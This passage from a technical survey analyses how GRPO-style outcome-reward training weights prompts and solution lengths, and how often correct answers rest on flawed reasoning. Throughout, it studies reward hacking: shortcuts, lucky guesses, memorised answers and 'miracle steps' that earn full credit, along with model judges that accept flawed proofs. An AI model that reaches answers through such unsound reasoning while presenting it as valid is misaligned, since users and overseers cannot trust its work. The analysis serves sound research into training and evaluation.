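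Across prompts, the division can change whether training encourages or discourages a behavior. For example, a shortcut might raise the success rate by 2 points on problems the model solves 5 percent of the time and lower it by 2.4 points on equally many problems it solves half of the time. Overall accuracy falls, so Dr. GRPO discourages the shortcut. With groups of eight, GRPO gives the gain on the harder problems as much weight as a gain of about 2.7 points on the easier ones. That exceeds the 2.4-point loss, so GRPO encourages the shortcut. Both methods would treat sound reasoning with the same effects on accuracy in the same way.

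The arcsine identity and the formula for a single group are proved. The claim that the division makes reasoning worse is an inference from them, and whether it holds depends on how many of the rare correct answers are guesses.

### The case for keeping the division

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, argue that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards acts as an adaptive step size. A large step can overshoot where the gradient changes quickly as the weights move. They prove, for a simplified policy, that this curvature is small when the rewards for a prompt vary little, so training can safely take relatively larger steps on very hard and very easy prompts. Their proof assumes that each question has exactly one correct output, so it doesn't cover questions that have both a sound solution and a flawed positive. The theory therefore shows that the division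 can speed up learning, but not which kind of correct solution the model learns.

In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the version with the division scored about 3 points higher than the version without it on easier problems and 7 points higher on harder ones after 300 iterations, though the gap later narrowed. The difference disappeared with a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems.

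Results differ when correctness is partly a matter of chance. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) cites work from 2025 by Bereket and Leskovec, who trained models to predict random outcomes. GRPO made the models overconfident, and removing its division by the standard deviation fixed this.

### Dividing by the length of the solution

GRPO averages the token scores within each rollout before it averages over the group, so each token gets the rollout's advantage divided by the rollout's length. In a group split evenly between correct and wrong solutions, the advantages are +1 and −1. Each token of a correct 200-token solution then gets 1/200, or 0.005, while each token of a correct 1,000-token solution gets 0.001. For wrong solutions of the same lengths, the values are −0.005 and −0.001. GRPO therefore reinforces or penalizes each token of the short solution five times as strongly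 as each token of the long one.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that dividing by length does not necessarily weaken a longer solution's total effect, because it has more tokens to add up. This is true of the whole rollout, but a single token, such as the one that starts a check of the result, can determine whether a solution becomes short or long, and the update to that token does shrink with length. Fatemi and colleagues compare the first tokens of two correct solutions with equal advantages and find that the shorter solution generally gets the stronger reinforcement. They also argue that failures lengthen solutions for a separate reason, which is that a negative advantage makes the token that ends the text less likely. That effect would remain without dividing by length.

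Wrong solutions already tend to be longer than correct ones. Fatemi and colleagues found that a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 3,518 tokens in its correct answers to MATH problems and 11,519 in its wrong ones. At these lengths, if a wrong solution and a correct one had equally large advantages, each token in the wrong solution would get less than a third of the push that each token in the correct one gets.

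The two divisions compound when a guess is short and the problem is hard. A 200-token guess that is the only correct answer among eight gets 2.65/200, or 0.013 per token. That is about 13 times the 0.001 per token for a sound 1,000-token solution that is one of four correct answers among eight. Under Dr. GRPO, each token of the guess would get only 1.75 times as much credit as each token of the sound solution. This matters because, in the experiment by Qian and colleagues, short correct rollouts on hard problems were the most likely to be correct by chance.

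### Training without the divisions

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, solutions kept getting longer even when the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on five test sets substantially shorter, with similar accuracy. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern. These runs show that part of the growth in length can come from GRPO's formula, although researchers had often taken such growth, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, as a sign that a model was learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues scored only final answers, so the runs don't show that the remaining reasoning was sounder.

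The length bias also occurs outside GRPO. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although the PPO objective doesn't contain it. Incorrect responses seem to affect length most. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler method produced longer outputs when trained on both correct and incorrect responses than when trained only on correct ones.

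*DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps the division by the standard deviation but changes the averaging over tokens. It divides the summed scores of all tokens in the group by the total number of tokens, so tokens with the same advantage count equally whether their rollout is short or long. The team made this change because, under GRPO's averaging, the model learned too little from good long solutions and was barely penalized for gibberish and repetition in bad ones. Adding the new averaging to a 32-billion-parameter model's training raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 41 to 42 percent, though the team also reports more stable training. The next change, replacing groups whose answers were all correct or all incorrect, raised the score to 50 percent.

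The choice of formula also made little difference in a small experiment in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026). Hou trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 80 steps with four variants of the formula, using two random seeds for each. The variants' average accuracies ranged from 49.7 to 53.7 percent, while the two seeds of a single variant differed by up to 1.8 points. Dr. GRPO scored slightly higher than the other variants. The runs were short, and solutions in a longer run with the standard formula averaged little more than 100 tokens, so the length bias could have had little effect.

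### Why groups misjudge hard and easy prompts

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a distortion that remains even without either division, because only groups with both right and wrong answers change the model. If the model solves a problem 5 percent of the time, any group of eight that contains a correct answer has a mean reward of at least 0.125, which overstates the true success rate. A correct answer then gets an average advantage of 0.83 before any division, whereas a baseline of 0.05 would give it 0.95. If the model solves a problem 95 percent of the time, the mean reward of these mixed groups understates the success rate, and a correct answer gets an average advantage of about 0.145 instead of 0.05.

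Yang and colleagues prove that, in such mixed groups, advantages are on average too small for prompts with a success rate below one half and too large for those above it. They also prove that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove this bias. The errors cancel when the average includes the groups that are all right or all wrong, so the result doesn't extend to training as a whole. It is also compatible with the difficulty bias, which concerns how much weight prompts get relative to each other.

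To compensate, the team developed HA-DW, which keeps a running estimate of the model's overall success rate. On prompts with a success rate below this estimate, it increases the credit for correct answers and reduces the penalty for wrong ones. On easier prompts it does the reverse. HA-DW raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5 percent under GRPO to 48.7 percent, and that of Qwen3-8B-Base from 49.6 to 52.5 percent. On a set of 500 MATH problems, the smaller model improved by 3.4 points on the hardest levels and hardly changed on the others.

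Replacing the running estimate with a fixed threshold still gave the smaller model 47.8 to 48.1 percent, so much of the gain came from shifting credit toward rare successes. Someone worried about lucky guesses would instead give rare successes less credit. The higher scores indicate that enough of the rare correct answers contained something worth learning, but the benchmarks check only final answers, so they can't show whether that was valid reasoning or a shortcut that often works.

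## When outcome rewards favour correct reasoning on average

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, but sound reasoning still earns more reward on average if it reaches the right answer more often. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) formalize this idea as a theorem about GRPO in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Because the theorem concerns averages, an individual response with flawed reasoning and a correct answer can earn full credit even when the theorem holds.

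### The theorem and its proof

For a given prompt, let $p$ be the share of the model's rollouts that contain sound reasoning. Sound rollouts reach the right answer with probability $\alpha$, and unsound ones with probability $\beta$. Wen and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, because pretraining has given the model enough knowledge and logic for correct reasoning to lead to correct answers more often. They also assume that the group of rollouts is large and contains both right and wrong answers. Under these assumptions, the expected advantage is positive for sound rollouts and negative for unsound ones.

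The proof compares each kind of rollout with the average. The mean reward is

$$\mu = p\,\alpha + (1-p)\,\beta$$

In a large group, the observed mean is close to $\mu$ and the standard deviation is close to $\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. A sound rollout earns $\alpha$ on average, so its expected advantage is $(\alpha-\mu)/\sigma$. For an unsound one it is $(\beta-\mu)/\sigma$. Inserting the formula for $\mu$ gives

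$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{A} \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat{A} \mid \text{unsound}] = -\frac{p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

Both signs depend only on whether $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$.

Wen and colleagues conclude from this that each update makes sound reasoning more likely. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) supplies a calculation for this step, using a simplified policy that picks a whole response in a single choice. Each possible response has a score, called a logit, that determines its probability. The expected change in a logit is the step size times the response's probability times its mean advantage. Advantages average to zero, so with only two possible responses, the sound one's logit rises by as much as the unsound one's falls. The step is less certain for a real model, which makes thousands of token choices with shared weights.

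### Two worked examples

Suppose 40 percent of rollouts are sound and reach the right answer 90 percent of the time, while the others reach it 30 percent of the time. The mean reward is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54, and the standard deviation is 0.498. The expected advantage is (0.9 − 0.54)/0.498 = +0.72 for a sound rollout and (0.3 − 0.54)/0.498 = −0.48 for an unsound one.

Now suppose that the unsound rollouts use a shortcut that works 95 percent of the time. The shortcut beats careful work, and the signs reverse:

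| | Unsound reasoning succeeds 30% of the time | Unsound reasoning succeeds 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Expected advantage, sound | +0.72 | −0.12 |
| Expected advantage, unsound | −0.48 | +0.08 |
| Advantage of any correct rollout | +0.92 | +0.27 |
| Advantage of any wrong rollout | −1.08 | −3.64 |
| Unsound share of correct rollouts | 33% | 61% |

Even in the favorable case, an unsound rollout that reaches the right answer gets +0.92, the same as a sound one. A third of all correct rollouts are unsound in this way. Unsound reasoning loses credit on average only because the other 70 percent of unsound rollouts fail and get −1.08 each.

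*Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) points out that rewarding a correct answer reached through flawed reasoning also changes the credit given to the other rollouts in its group. If four of eight rollouts are correct and one of those four has flawed reasoning, all four get +1 and the wrong ones get −1. If the flawed rollout had earned no reward, the three sound rollouts would get +1.29 and the other five, including the flawed one, would get −0.77.

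### The answer as an imperfect test of reasoning

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses the same algebra to study checkers that make mistakes. It shows that the expected advantages of good and bad solutions differ by $J/\sigma$, where $J$ is Youden's index, the checker's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. Checking the final answer is likewise an imperfect test of sound reasoning. Sound rollouts pass with probability $\alpha$ and unsound ones with probability $\beta$, so $J = \alpha - \beta$, which is 0.6 in the first example and −0.05 in the second.

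Rad and colleagues turn the difference into an equation for how training proceeds. In the simplest case, with one sound and one unsound way of reasoning, the unsound share $u$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[u(1-u)\big]^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $J$ is positive, the unsound share shrinks toward zero. If $J$ is zero, the share only drifts at random, and if $J$ is negative, unsound reasoning takes over. The size of $J$ affects the speed but not the end point.

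The last part of the decline is slow. When sound reasoning sometimes fails to reach the correct answer, the unsound share eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of steps, so halving it again takes as many steps as all the training before. Under the equation, a model that never reasons soundly on a prompt also never learns to, because there is no sound reasoning to reinforce. These results treat $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as constant, whereas Wen and colleagues expect $\alpha$ to rise and $\beta$ to fall as the model improves.

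### Small groups add noise but keep the signs

The assumption of a large group matters little. A rollout's advantage depends only on its own reward and the rewards of the others, so sound and unsound rollouts with the same reward have the same expected advantage, $a$ if the answer is correct and $b$ if it is wrong. Since advantages average to zero, the expected advantages of sound and unsound rollouts are exactly $(\alpha-\mu)(a-b)$ and $(\beta-\mu)(a-b)$. Correct rollouts never get a negative advantage and wrong ones never get a positive one, so $a-b$ is positive for any group size of two or more. In the first example, the expected advantages are +0.67 and −0.45 with groups of eight, compared with +0.72 and −0.48 under the large-group assumption.

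Small groups make individual updates noisier. Rad and colleagues compare this noise to genetic drift and find that it shrinks with the square root of the group size, so quadrupling the group size halves it. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are close, the noise can outweigh the systematic effect for a long time.

The requirement that a group contain both right and wrong answers matters more. Once every rollout for a prompt reaches the right answer, the advantages are zero, so training on that prompt no longer corrects flaws in the reasoning. In Wen and colleagues' own training run, most questions approached this state while some solutions with correct answers still contained errors.

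### When unsound reasoning succeeds as often

Whether $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$ depends partly on what counts as sound. If every step up to the answer must be valid, sound rollouts almost never fail, and $\alpha$ is close to 1. Careful attempts that contain a slip then count as unsound and lower $\beta$, so the assumption nearly always holds. But a model starts on a method before it has made any slip, so whether the method spreads depends on its overall success rate, slips included. The second example compares methods this way, with careful work failing 10 percent of the time and the shortcut only 5 percent.

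Wen and colleagues stated the theorem for any prompt in their 2025 preprint, but the published version covers only prompts that satisfy the assumptions. In both versions, they acknowledge that a model may have biases from pretraining that happen to produce right answers, and that GRPO would reinforce those biases. In the preprint, they also apply the same formula to long and short solutions and conclude that training favors long ones if they are right more often. The proof works for any property of a rollout that makes a right answer more likely, including soundness.

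The training setup can reverse the inequality. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) gives an example in which the training prompt contains a hint. A shortcut always succeeds with the hint and always fails without it, while robust reasoning succeeds only some of the time even with the hint. Training on the hinted prompt pushes the model to use the shortcut every time, which is the worst possible policy for the original prompt, where there is no hint.

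In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in effect prove a counter-theorem. They assume that a shortcut predicts the reward so well on the training problems that the correct logic adds nothing, and that the shortcut is much easier to learn. Outcome training is then biased toward the shortcut. In the terms of Wen and colleagues' theorem, this is close to $\alpha = \beta$, where GRPO favors neither kind of reasoning and ease of learning can determine which one the model learns. The proof shows that a shortcut solution with nearly the best possible reward exists, but the conclusion that training prefers it depends on the assumption about ease of learning. Chen and colleagues also argue that more data of the same kind doesn't help. This fits the formula, because $\beta$ falls only if the new problems include some on which the shortcut fails.

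### Which answers are easy to guess

For a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing gives a $\beta$ of 0.25. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, also estimated guess rates for about 7,400 training problems from MATH, based on the form of the answer:

| Form of the answer | Share of problems | Chance that a random guess is right |
|---|---|---|
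| Integer from −10 to 10 | 24.4% | 4.8% |
| Other integer from −100 to 100 | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Simple fraction | 7.5% | 1.0% |
| One of a few listed options | 0.6% | 20% |
| Percentage | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Expression, larger integer or other open form | 44.1% | about 0% |

Wang and colleagues emphasize that 56 percent of the problems have answers from a limited set. But a random guess is right only about 1.5 percent of the time, averaged over all problems. A model can guess better than that because some integers are more common answers and the problem often rules out many candidates.

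Pure guessing rarely reverses the theorem's result. As in the earlier eight-option example, a guess usually succeeds less often than the average rollout, so it loses credit on average. With four options, guessing is more successful than careful reasoning only when careful attempts succeed less than a quarter of the time, which can happen when the wrong options match common mistakes.

Memorized answers and reliable patterns are more dangerous, since they can bring $\beta$ close to 1. A model that has memorized the answer to a problem from its pretraining data gets the reward whatever reasoning it writes first. Programming problems have a low $\beta$ because the checker runs the code and, as Wen and colleagues note, a guess is much less likely to pass. That depends on the tests being thorough. Answers that are long expressions or large integers are also hard to guess.

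Wang and colleagues tested whether lucky guesses harm training in practice. Their method, SignBalance, gives every correct rollout the same advantage, however rare correct answers are in its group, and scales the penalty for wrong ones so that the advantages sum to zero. They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on MATH. On four tests with limited answer sets, it averaged 43.1 percent with SignBalance and 38.5 percent with GRPO. On four tests with open answers, the two methods differed by 0.2 points. This pattern fits their explanation, but DAPO, which still gives rare successes extra credit, reached 42.8 percent on the first four tests.

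### One average for many kinds of unsound reasoning

The theorem treats all unsound rollouts as one class, but shortcuts and careless calculations can have very different success rates. In the first example, 60 percent of rollouts are unsound. These might include a shortcut that 10 percent of all rollouts use and that works 95 percent of the time. The other 50 percent might be careless attempts that succeed 17 percent of the time. The average $\beta$ is still 0.3 and the theorem still holds. But the shortcut's expected advantage is +0.82, higher than the +0.72 for sound reasoning, while the expected advantage of the careless attempts is −0.74.

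Training then makes both sound reasoning and the shortcut more common. As the careless attempts disappear, the shortcut makes up a larger share of the unsound rollouts, and $\beta$ rises. Once that share passes about 94 percent, $\beta$ exceeds 0.9 and the signs reverse. Unsound reasoning may be rare by then, and the reversed effect is weak, but $\beta$ has risen, whereas Wen and colleagues expect it to fall.

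*Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) provides evidence of this selection among methods. After reinforcement learning, models used reasoning patterns with higher success rates more often and largely dropped those with lower ones. In Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, each pattern's success rate stayed about the same, so the improvement came mainly from a change in how often models used each pattern.

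### Prompts that share weights

The theorem applies to one prompt at a time, but a real model uses the same weights for all prompts. Suppose the model can't tell the two kinds of problem in the worked examples apart and uses the shortcut equally often on both. The difference in expected advantage between sound and unsound reasoning is +1.20 on the first kind and −0.20 on the second. If the second kind is more than about six times as common as the first, GRPO favours the shortcut on both, even though it usually fails on the first. Without the division by the standard deviation, the second kind would have to be twelve times as common.

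Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, studied this effect in agents, models that act over many turns. They first derived a result much like the theorem. If an agent takes an action with probability $q$ and the action adds a risk $r$ of failure, the action's expected advantage, weighted by how often the agent takes it, is $-r\,q(1-q)$. Training should therefore suppress harmful actions. In their runs, repetition was more common in failed attempts than in successful ones, yet the agent came to repeat some pointless actions more consistently.

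They attribute this to gradient coupling, in which an update on one prompt changes the model's behavior on similar prompts. To measure it, they trained on a single prompt and action from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and found that the probabilities of actions on other prompts also shifted, most strongly for the same action. An action that is right in one situation can therefore become more likely in a similar situation where it is wrong. The correction $r\,q(1-q)$ is largest when $q$ is 0.5 and weakens above that, so a bad habit that is already common is the hardest to remove. The experiment shows that coupling exists, but not that it caused the repetitions. Coupling may be weaker in mathematics, where problems resemble each other less than the steps of an agent's task do.

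Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem gives no guarantee for new problems. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) show that a model's method and accuracy can both change greatly on such problems. They gave a model with 7 billion parameters the code of a function and an output, and trained it to find two inputs that produce that output. The model learned to work backward through the function. On new functions of similar difficulty, it did so 85 percent of the time and reached about 90 percent accuracy. On three harder sets, it worked backward less than half of the time and otherwise tried inputs one by one. Accuracy fell to 6 percent on the hardest set, where inputs and outputs differed in length. Trying inputs is a valid method, so the model failed because it was inefficient rather than because its logic was wrong.

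Pang and Wang then replaced half of the training tasks with functions that have exactly one matching input. This nearly doubled the use of backward reasoning on the harder sets and raised accuracy there. They attribute this to a larger difference between the two methods' success rates when there is only one solution, which corresponds to a larger gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Cutting the limit on solution length from 8,000 to 5,000 tokens also made the model reason backward more often, as one would expect if trial and error needs more tokens. The model used backward reasoning most often when three quarters of the tasks had a single solution, but its accuracy was lower than with half, partly because it made mistakes in carrying out the method.

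## How often correct answers rest on flawed reasoning

The worked examples for Wen and colleagues' theorem used assumed success rates to calculate the share of correct rollouts with unsound reasoning. Researchers measure the actual share by collecting solutions with correct final answers and having people or a language model check the reasoning. Published rates range from 3 to 100 percent, depending on the model, the problems, the definition of a flaw and the judge.

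### Answer errors and reasoning errors

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on GSM8K in several ways and reported two error rates for each in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. The final-answer error rate is the share of problems with a wrong answer. The trace error rate is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. To estimate the trace error rate, the team had two people mark the first major mistake, if any, in each solution to 200 correctly answered problems per model. A major mistake was a step that stated something incorrect or that the solution would have to undo to succeed.

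Two versions of the model had similar accuracy but differed in how often their reasoning was flawed. One was given only five example solutions and then trained repeatedly on its own solutions that had correct answers. It got 23.5 percent of answers wrong and had a trace error rate of 19.8 percent. The other was trained to imitate human-written solutions. It got 22.3 percent of answers wrong and had a trace error rate of 11.4 percent.

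The lowest trace error rate, 3.4 percent, came from a model that first imitated human solutions and then trained on its own solutions that a reward model scored highest. The reward model was trained only on whether final answers were correct, but its scores for individual steps agreed more with human judgments of those steps than with the final-answer labels. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to GSM8K, where it is hard to reach the right answer with wrong reasoning.

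The two raters often disagreed. The 19.8 percent rate is an average. Both raters found a mistake in 7.9 percent of the solutions, and at least one did in 31.7 percent, so they agreed on only a quarter of the solutions that either of them marked as flawed. For the model with a rate of 3.4 percent, they did not agree on any flawed solution.

### Olympiad problems

Correct answers rest on flawed reasoning much more often in competition problems. For *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both trained on outcome rewards. Their team is separate from the one that built DeepSeek-R1. Graduate students with competition experience compared the solutions with official ones, and three of them, one after another, reviewed each label. A solution counted as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps.

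On the 146 problems with a final answer, 80.1 percent of the answers were right but only 39.7 percent of the solutions were sound. The flawed share of correct answers was therefore about half, or 59 of 117:

| Source of the problems | Problems | Correct answers | Sound solutions | Flawed share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 | 46% |
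| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 31 | 13 | 0 | 100% |
| OpenMathReasoning, a public training dataset | 56 | 52 | 30 | 42% |

The paper's text describes 57.7 percent of the OpenMathReasoning solutions as flawed, but in its table 57.7 percent is the share of correct answers with sound reasoning. The IMO figure is based on only 13 correct answers.

Logical fallacies made up 59.8 percent of the primary errors and guesses 34.1 percent. One guess concerned a function with $f(0) = 1008$ that satisfies two inequalities for every $x$:

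$$f(x+4) - f(x) \le 2(x+1), \qquad f(x+12) - f(x) \ge 6(x+5)$$

The problem is to find $f(2016)/2016$. The model assumed that $f$ is quadratic, fitted the coefficients and got the correct answer, 504, but nothing in the problem implies that $f$ is quadratic. A sound solution applies the first inequality at $x$, $x+4$ and $x+8$ and adds the results, which shows that $f(x+12) - f(x)$ is at most $6(x+5)$. By the second inequality, it is also at least $6(x+5)$, so $f(x+4) - f(x)$ must equal $2(x+1)$ for every $x$. The model's quadratic also meets this condition.

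### Six kinds of flawed positive

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted the flaws in reasoning behind correct answers into types. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO and an outcome reward, and four annotators examined the model's correct answers on four mathematics benchmarks. The paper uses "false positives" for what this report calls flawed positives.

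| Type | What happens | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | The model divides by $x$ without checking that $x$ is not zero, and it isn't | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | An invalid method gives the right number, as when canceling the 6s in 16/64 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | The model tests a few cases and declares the rule general | 21 |
| Miracle step | After invalid or disconnected steps, the right result appears without a derivation | 21 |
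| Unverified assumption | The model assumes that a triangle is equilateral, and the best one is | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | The model gets −5 instead of 5, but the problem asks for the absolute value | 15 |

In one problem, each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The model counted each of the three movements as a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. Two rounds return any point to its starting position, so undoing two rounds gives the same correct answer as undoing six, (−7, −1).

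Miracle steps may come from remembered answers. When Mang and colleagues had the model answer without any reasoning, its 64 most likely answers included the right one for 83 percent of the problems with miracle steps and 63 percent of those with other flaws. For comparison, 64 different random integers from 0 to 999, the range of AIME answers, would include the right one 6.4 percent of the time. The team considers memorization during pretraining a likely contributor but acknowledges that the evidence is only correlational.

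### Repeated attempts inflate the score

Correct answers with flawed reasoning inflate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions has the correct final answer. On the 2024 AIME, Mang and colleagues' outcome-trained model reached a pass@1,024 of about 58 percent. The figure fell to 26.7 percent when a correct answer counted only if Gemini 2.5 Pro also accepted the reasoning behind it.

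Given enough attempts, a model that never solves a problem soundly can still be nearly certain to reach the right answer by luck. If it does so once in 200 attempts on average, its pass@1,024 is $1 - 0.995^{1024}$, or 99 percent. On the AIME, a program that picked random integers from 0 to 999 would have a pass@1,024 of 64 percent, higher than the trained model's. Mang and colleagues argue that the AIME has too many possible answers for guessing to explain their results, but that argument holds for a single attempt, not for 1,024.

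The verified figure may still be too high, because a problem counts as solved if the judge wrongly accepts even one flawed solution. If a problem has five correct answers from flawed reasoning and no sound solution, a judge that wrongly accepts 10 percent of flawed solutions will count the problem as solved 41 percent of the time.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, compared pass@k with a method that submits only the solution a reward model rates highest. Pass@k had far more correct answers, but a much higher share of them rested on flawed reasoning, so its lead shrank when humans graded the solutions. Drawing more samples did not close the gap between answer accuracy and human-verified accuracy.

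The flawed share also rose with problem difficulty and was higher for general-purpose models than for specialized ones. On AIME problems, for example, it was higher for Llama-3.1-70B than for a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, mainly because Llama skipped more reasoning and made more logical errors. Wang and colleagues did not test models that write long chains of reasoning.

### Stronger models

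Mang and colleagues also tested leading models from 2025 on 32 problems that their own model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never by sound reasoning. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. Strong models therefore still reach correct answers through flawed reasoning, but these rates may not hold for ordinary problems because the team chose problems that invite flawed solutions.

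In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) gave models 382 hard competition problems with known answers and asked for rigorous solutions. The open model GPT-OSS-120B first checked the answer, then checked whether each step followed from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed both checks on 93.4 percent of the problems, GPT-5.4 on 86.3 percent and the small Qwen3-8B on 8.1 percent.

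The paper doesn't report how many answers were correct regardless of the reasoning, but the pass rates set an upper limit on the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol failed one of the checks on 6.6 percent of the problems, so even if all of those answers were correct, only 6.6 percent of its correct answers would have flawed reasoning by this judge's standard. The same limit is 13.7 percent for GPT-5.4, and for Qwen3-8B it is too high to be informative.

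The rate was much higher across the benchmark's models as a whole. On 200 randomly chosen solutions, checking the answer alone matched GPT-5.4's verdict on the full proof only 73.0 percent of the time. Nearly all the mismatches must be correct answers whose proofs GPT-5.4 rejected, so it rejected the proofs for at least about a quarter of correct answers.

| Study | Model | Problems | Judge | Flawed share of correct answers |
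|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | 70B model trained on final answers | Grade-school word problems | Two human raters, averaged | 19.8% |
| Uesato and colleagues | Same base model, with human solutions and a reward model | Grade-school word problems | Two human raters, averaged | 3.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B | Olympiad problems | Graduate students; every step must follow | 50% |
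| Mang and colleagues | GPT-5 | 32 problems that invite flawed solutions | Human experts | 14% |
| Mang and colleagues | o4-mini | 32 problems that invite flawed solutions | Human experts | 48% |
| Petrov and colleagues | Mixed, 200 solutions | Hard competition problems | GPT-5.4, full proof | At least about 25% |
| Petrov and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | Hard competition problems | GPT-OSS-120B, completeness | At most 6.6% |

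### What counts as a flaw

Wang and colleagues let their human graders ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer, whereas *Right Is Not Enough* counted a solution as flawed if it had a single invalid step. This difference matters in one of the paper's examples, where a station picks its password each week at random from the three it did not use the week before. The problem asks for the probability that password A, used in week 1, is used again in week 7. The model worked this out correctly week by week and got 61/243. It then checked the result with a general formula, in which it made two sign errors that canceled out. The annotators labeled the solution flawed, although the answer did not depend on the check.

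The flaw types in Mang and colleagues' taxonomy also differ in severity. Neglected preconditions and irrelevant errors make up 49 of the 131 flaws, or 37 percent. Many of these would not count under a rule that allows harmless slips, but a miracle step would count under any rule.

Missing steps are harder to classify than wrong ones. A competition grader deducts points for an unproved claim even if it is true, but reference solutions skip steps that experts find obvious. Omissions are a common reason for low marks. In *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad combinatorics, 41.2 percent of the proofs that did not get full credit lacked the central idea. False lemmas, faulty inductions, unjustified leaps and incomplete case analyses together accounted for 25.5 percent.

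How much a model writes down depends partly on the prompt. When Petrov and colleagues strongly urged GPT-5.6 Sol to be brief, its pass rate fell by 31.7 percentage points. They attribute such drops to models skipping important steps or asserting them without proof. The model could evidently justify many of these steps, since it did so under the standard prompt.

Their judge also read only the final response, not the thinking before it, but GRPO gives credit to the whole rollout. A final response can be incomplete even when the thinking contains a full derivation, or look neat when the model guessed the answer, so the rate of flawed reasoning in final responses is an uncertain guide to how much flawed reasoning gets reinforced in training.

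### Errors of model judges

Human grading is slow, so most large measurements use a language model as the judge. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. It ranged from 76.6 percent for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

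Even the best of these judges can badly distort a low rate. Let $r$ be the true share of flawed solutions, $s$ the share of flawed solutions that the judge flags (its recall), and $f$ the share of sound solutions that it flags by mistake. The measured rate $m$ and the true rate are then

$$m = r\,s + (1-r)\,f, \qquad r = \frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

The denominator $s-f$ is Youden's index for the judge. Suppose a judge flags 87.7 percent of flawed solutions and 12.3 percent of sound ones. If 10 percent of solutions are flawed, it flags 19.8 percent of all solutions, and only 44 percent of those are actually flawed (its precision). If half of the solutions are flawed, it wrongly flags as many as it misses, so it flags the correct total of 50 percent. A judge of this quality could confirm the high rates on olympiad problems but not a rate of a few percent for a strong model.

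Judges can accept flawed proofs and reject correct ones. Naik and colleagues found that some judges repeat a flawed argument and approve it, while others supply a missing justification and accept the proof as if it had been there. A prompt requiring strict step-by-step grading nearly eliminated such approvals for most models, but it also made them reject many correct proofs. With this prompt, GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 points. The team suggests that a judge working step by step can miss how the rest of a proof resolves an apparent problem in one step.

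With one of the more useful prompts, the judge repairs the proof and rejects it if the repair is not trivial. For smaller models, combining 12 verdicts from varied prompts and accepting a proof only if at least 8 were favorable raised balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points.

*Right Is Not Enough* tested how well language models detect flawed solutions. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 52.9 for QwQ-32B to 83.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving QwQ-32B a list of common errors raised its score to 66.7, and also having it check each step separately raised the score to 74.3. But F1 depends on the share of solutions that are flawed. On the 146 problems with final answers, that share was 60 percent, so a judge that rejected every solution would score 75.

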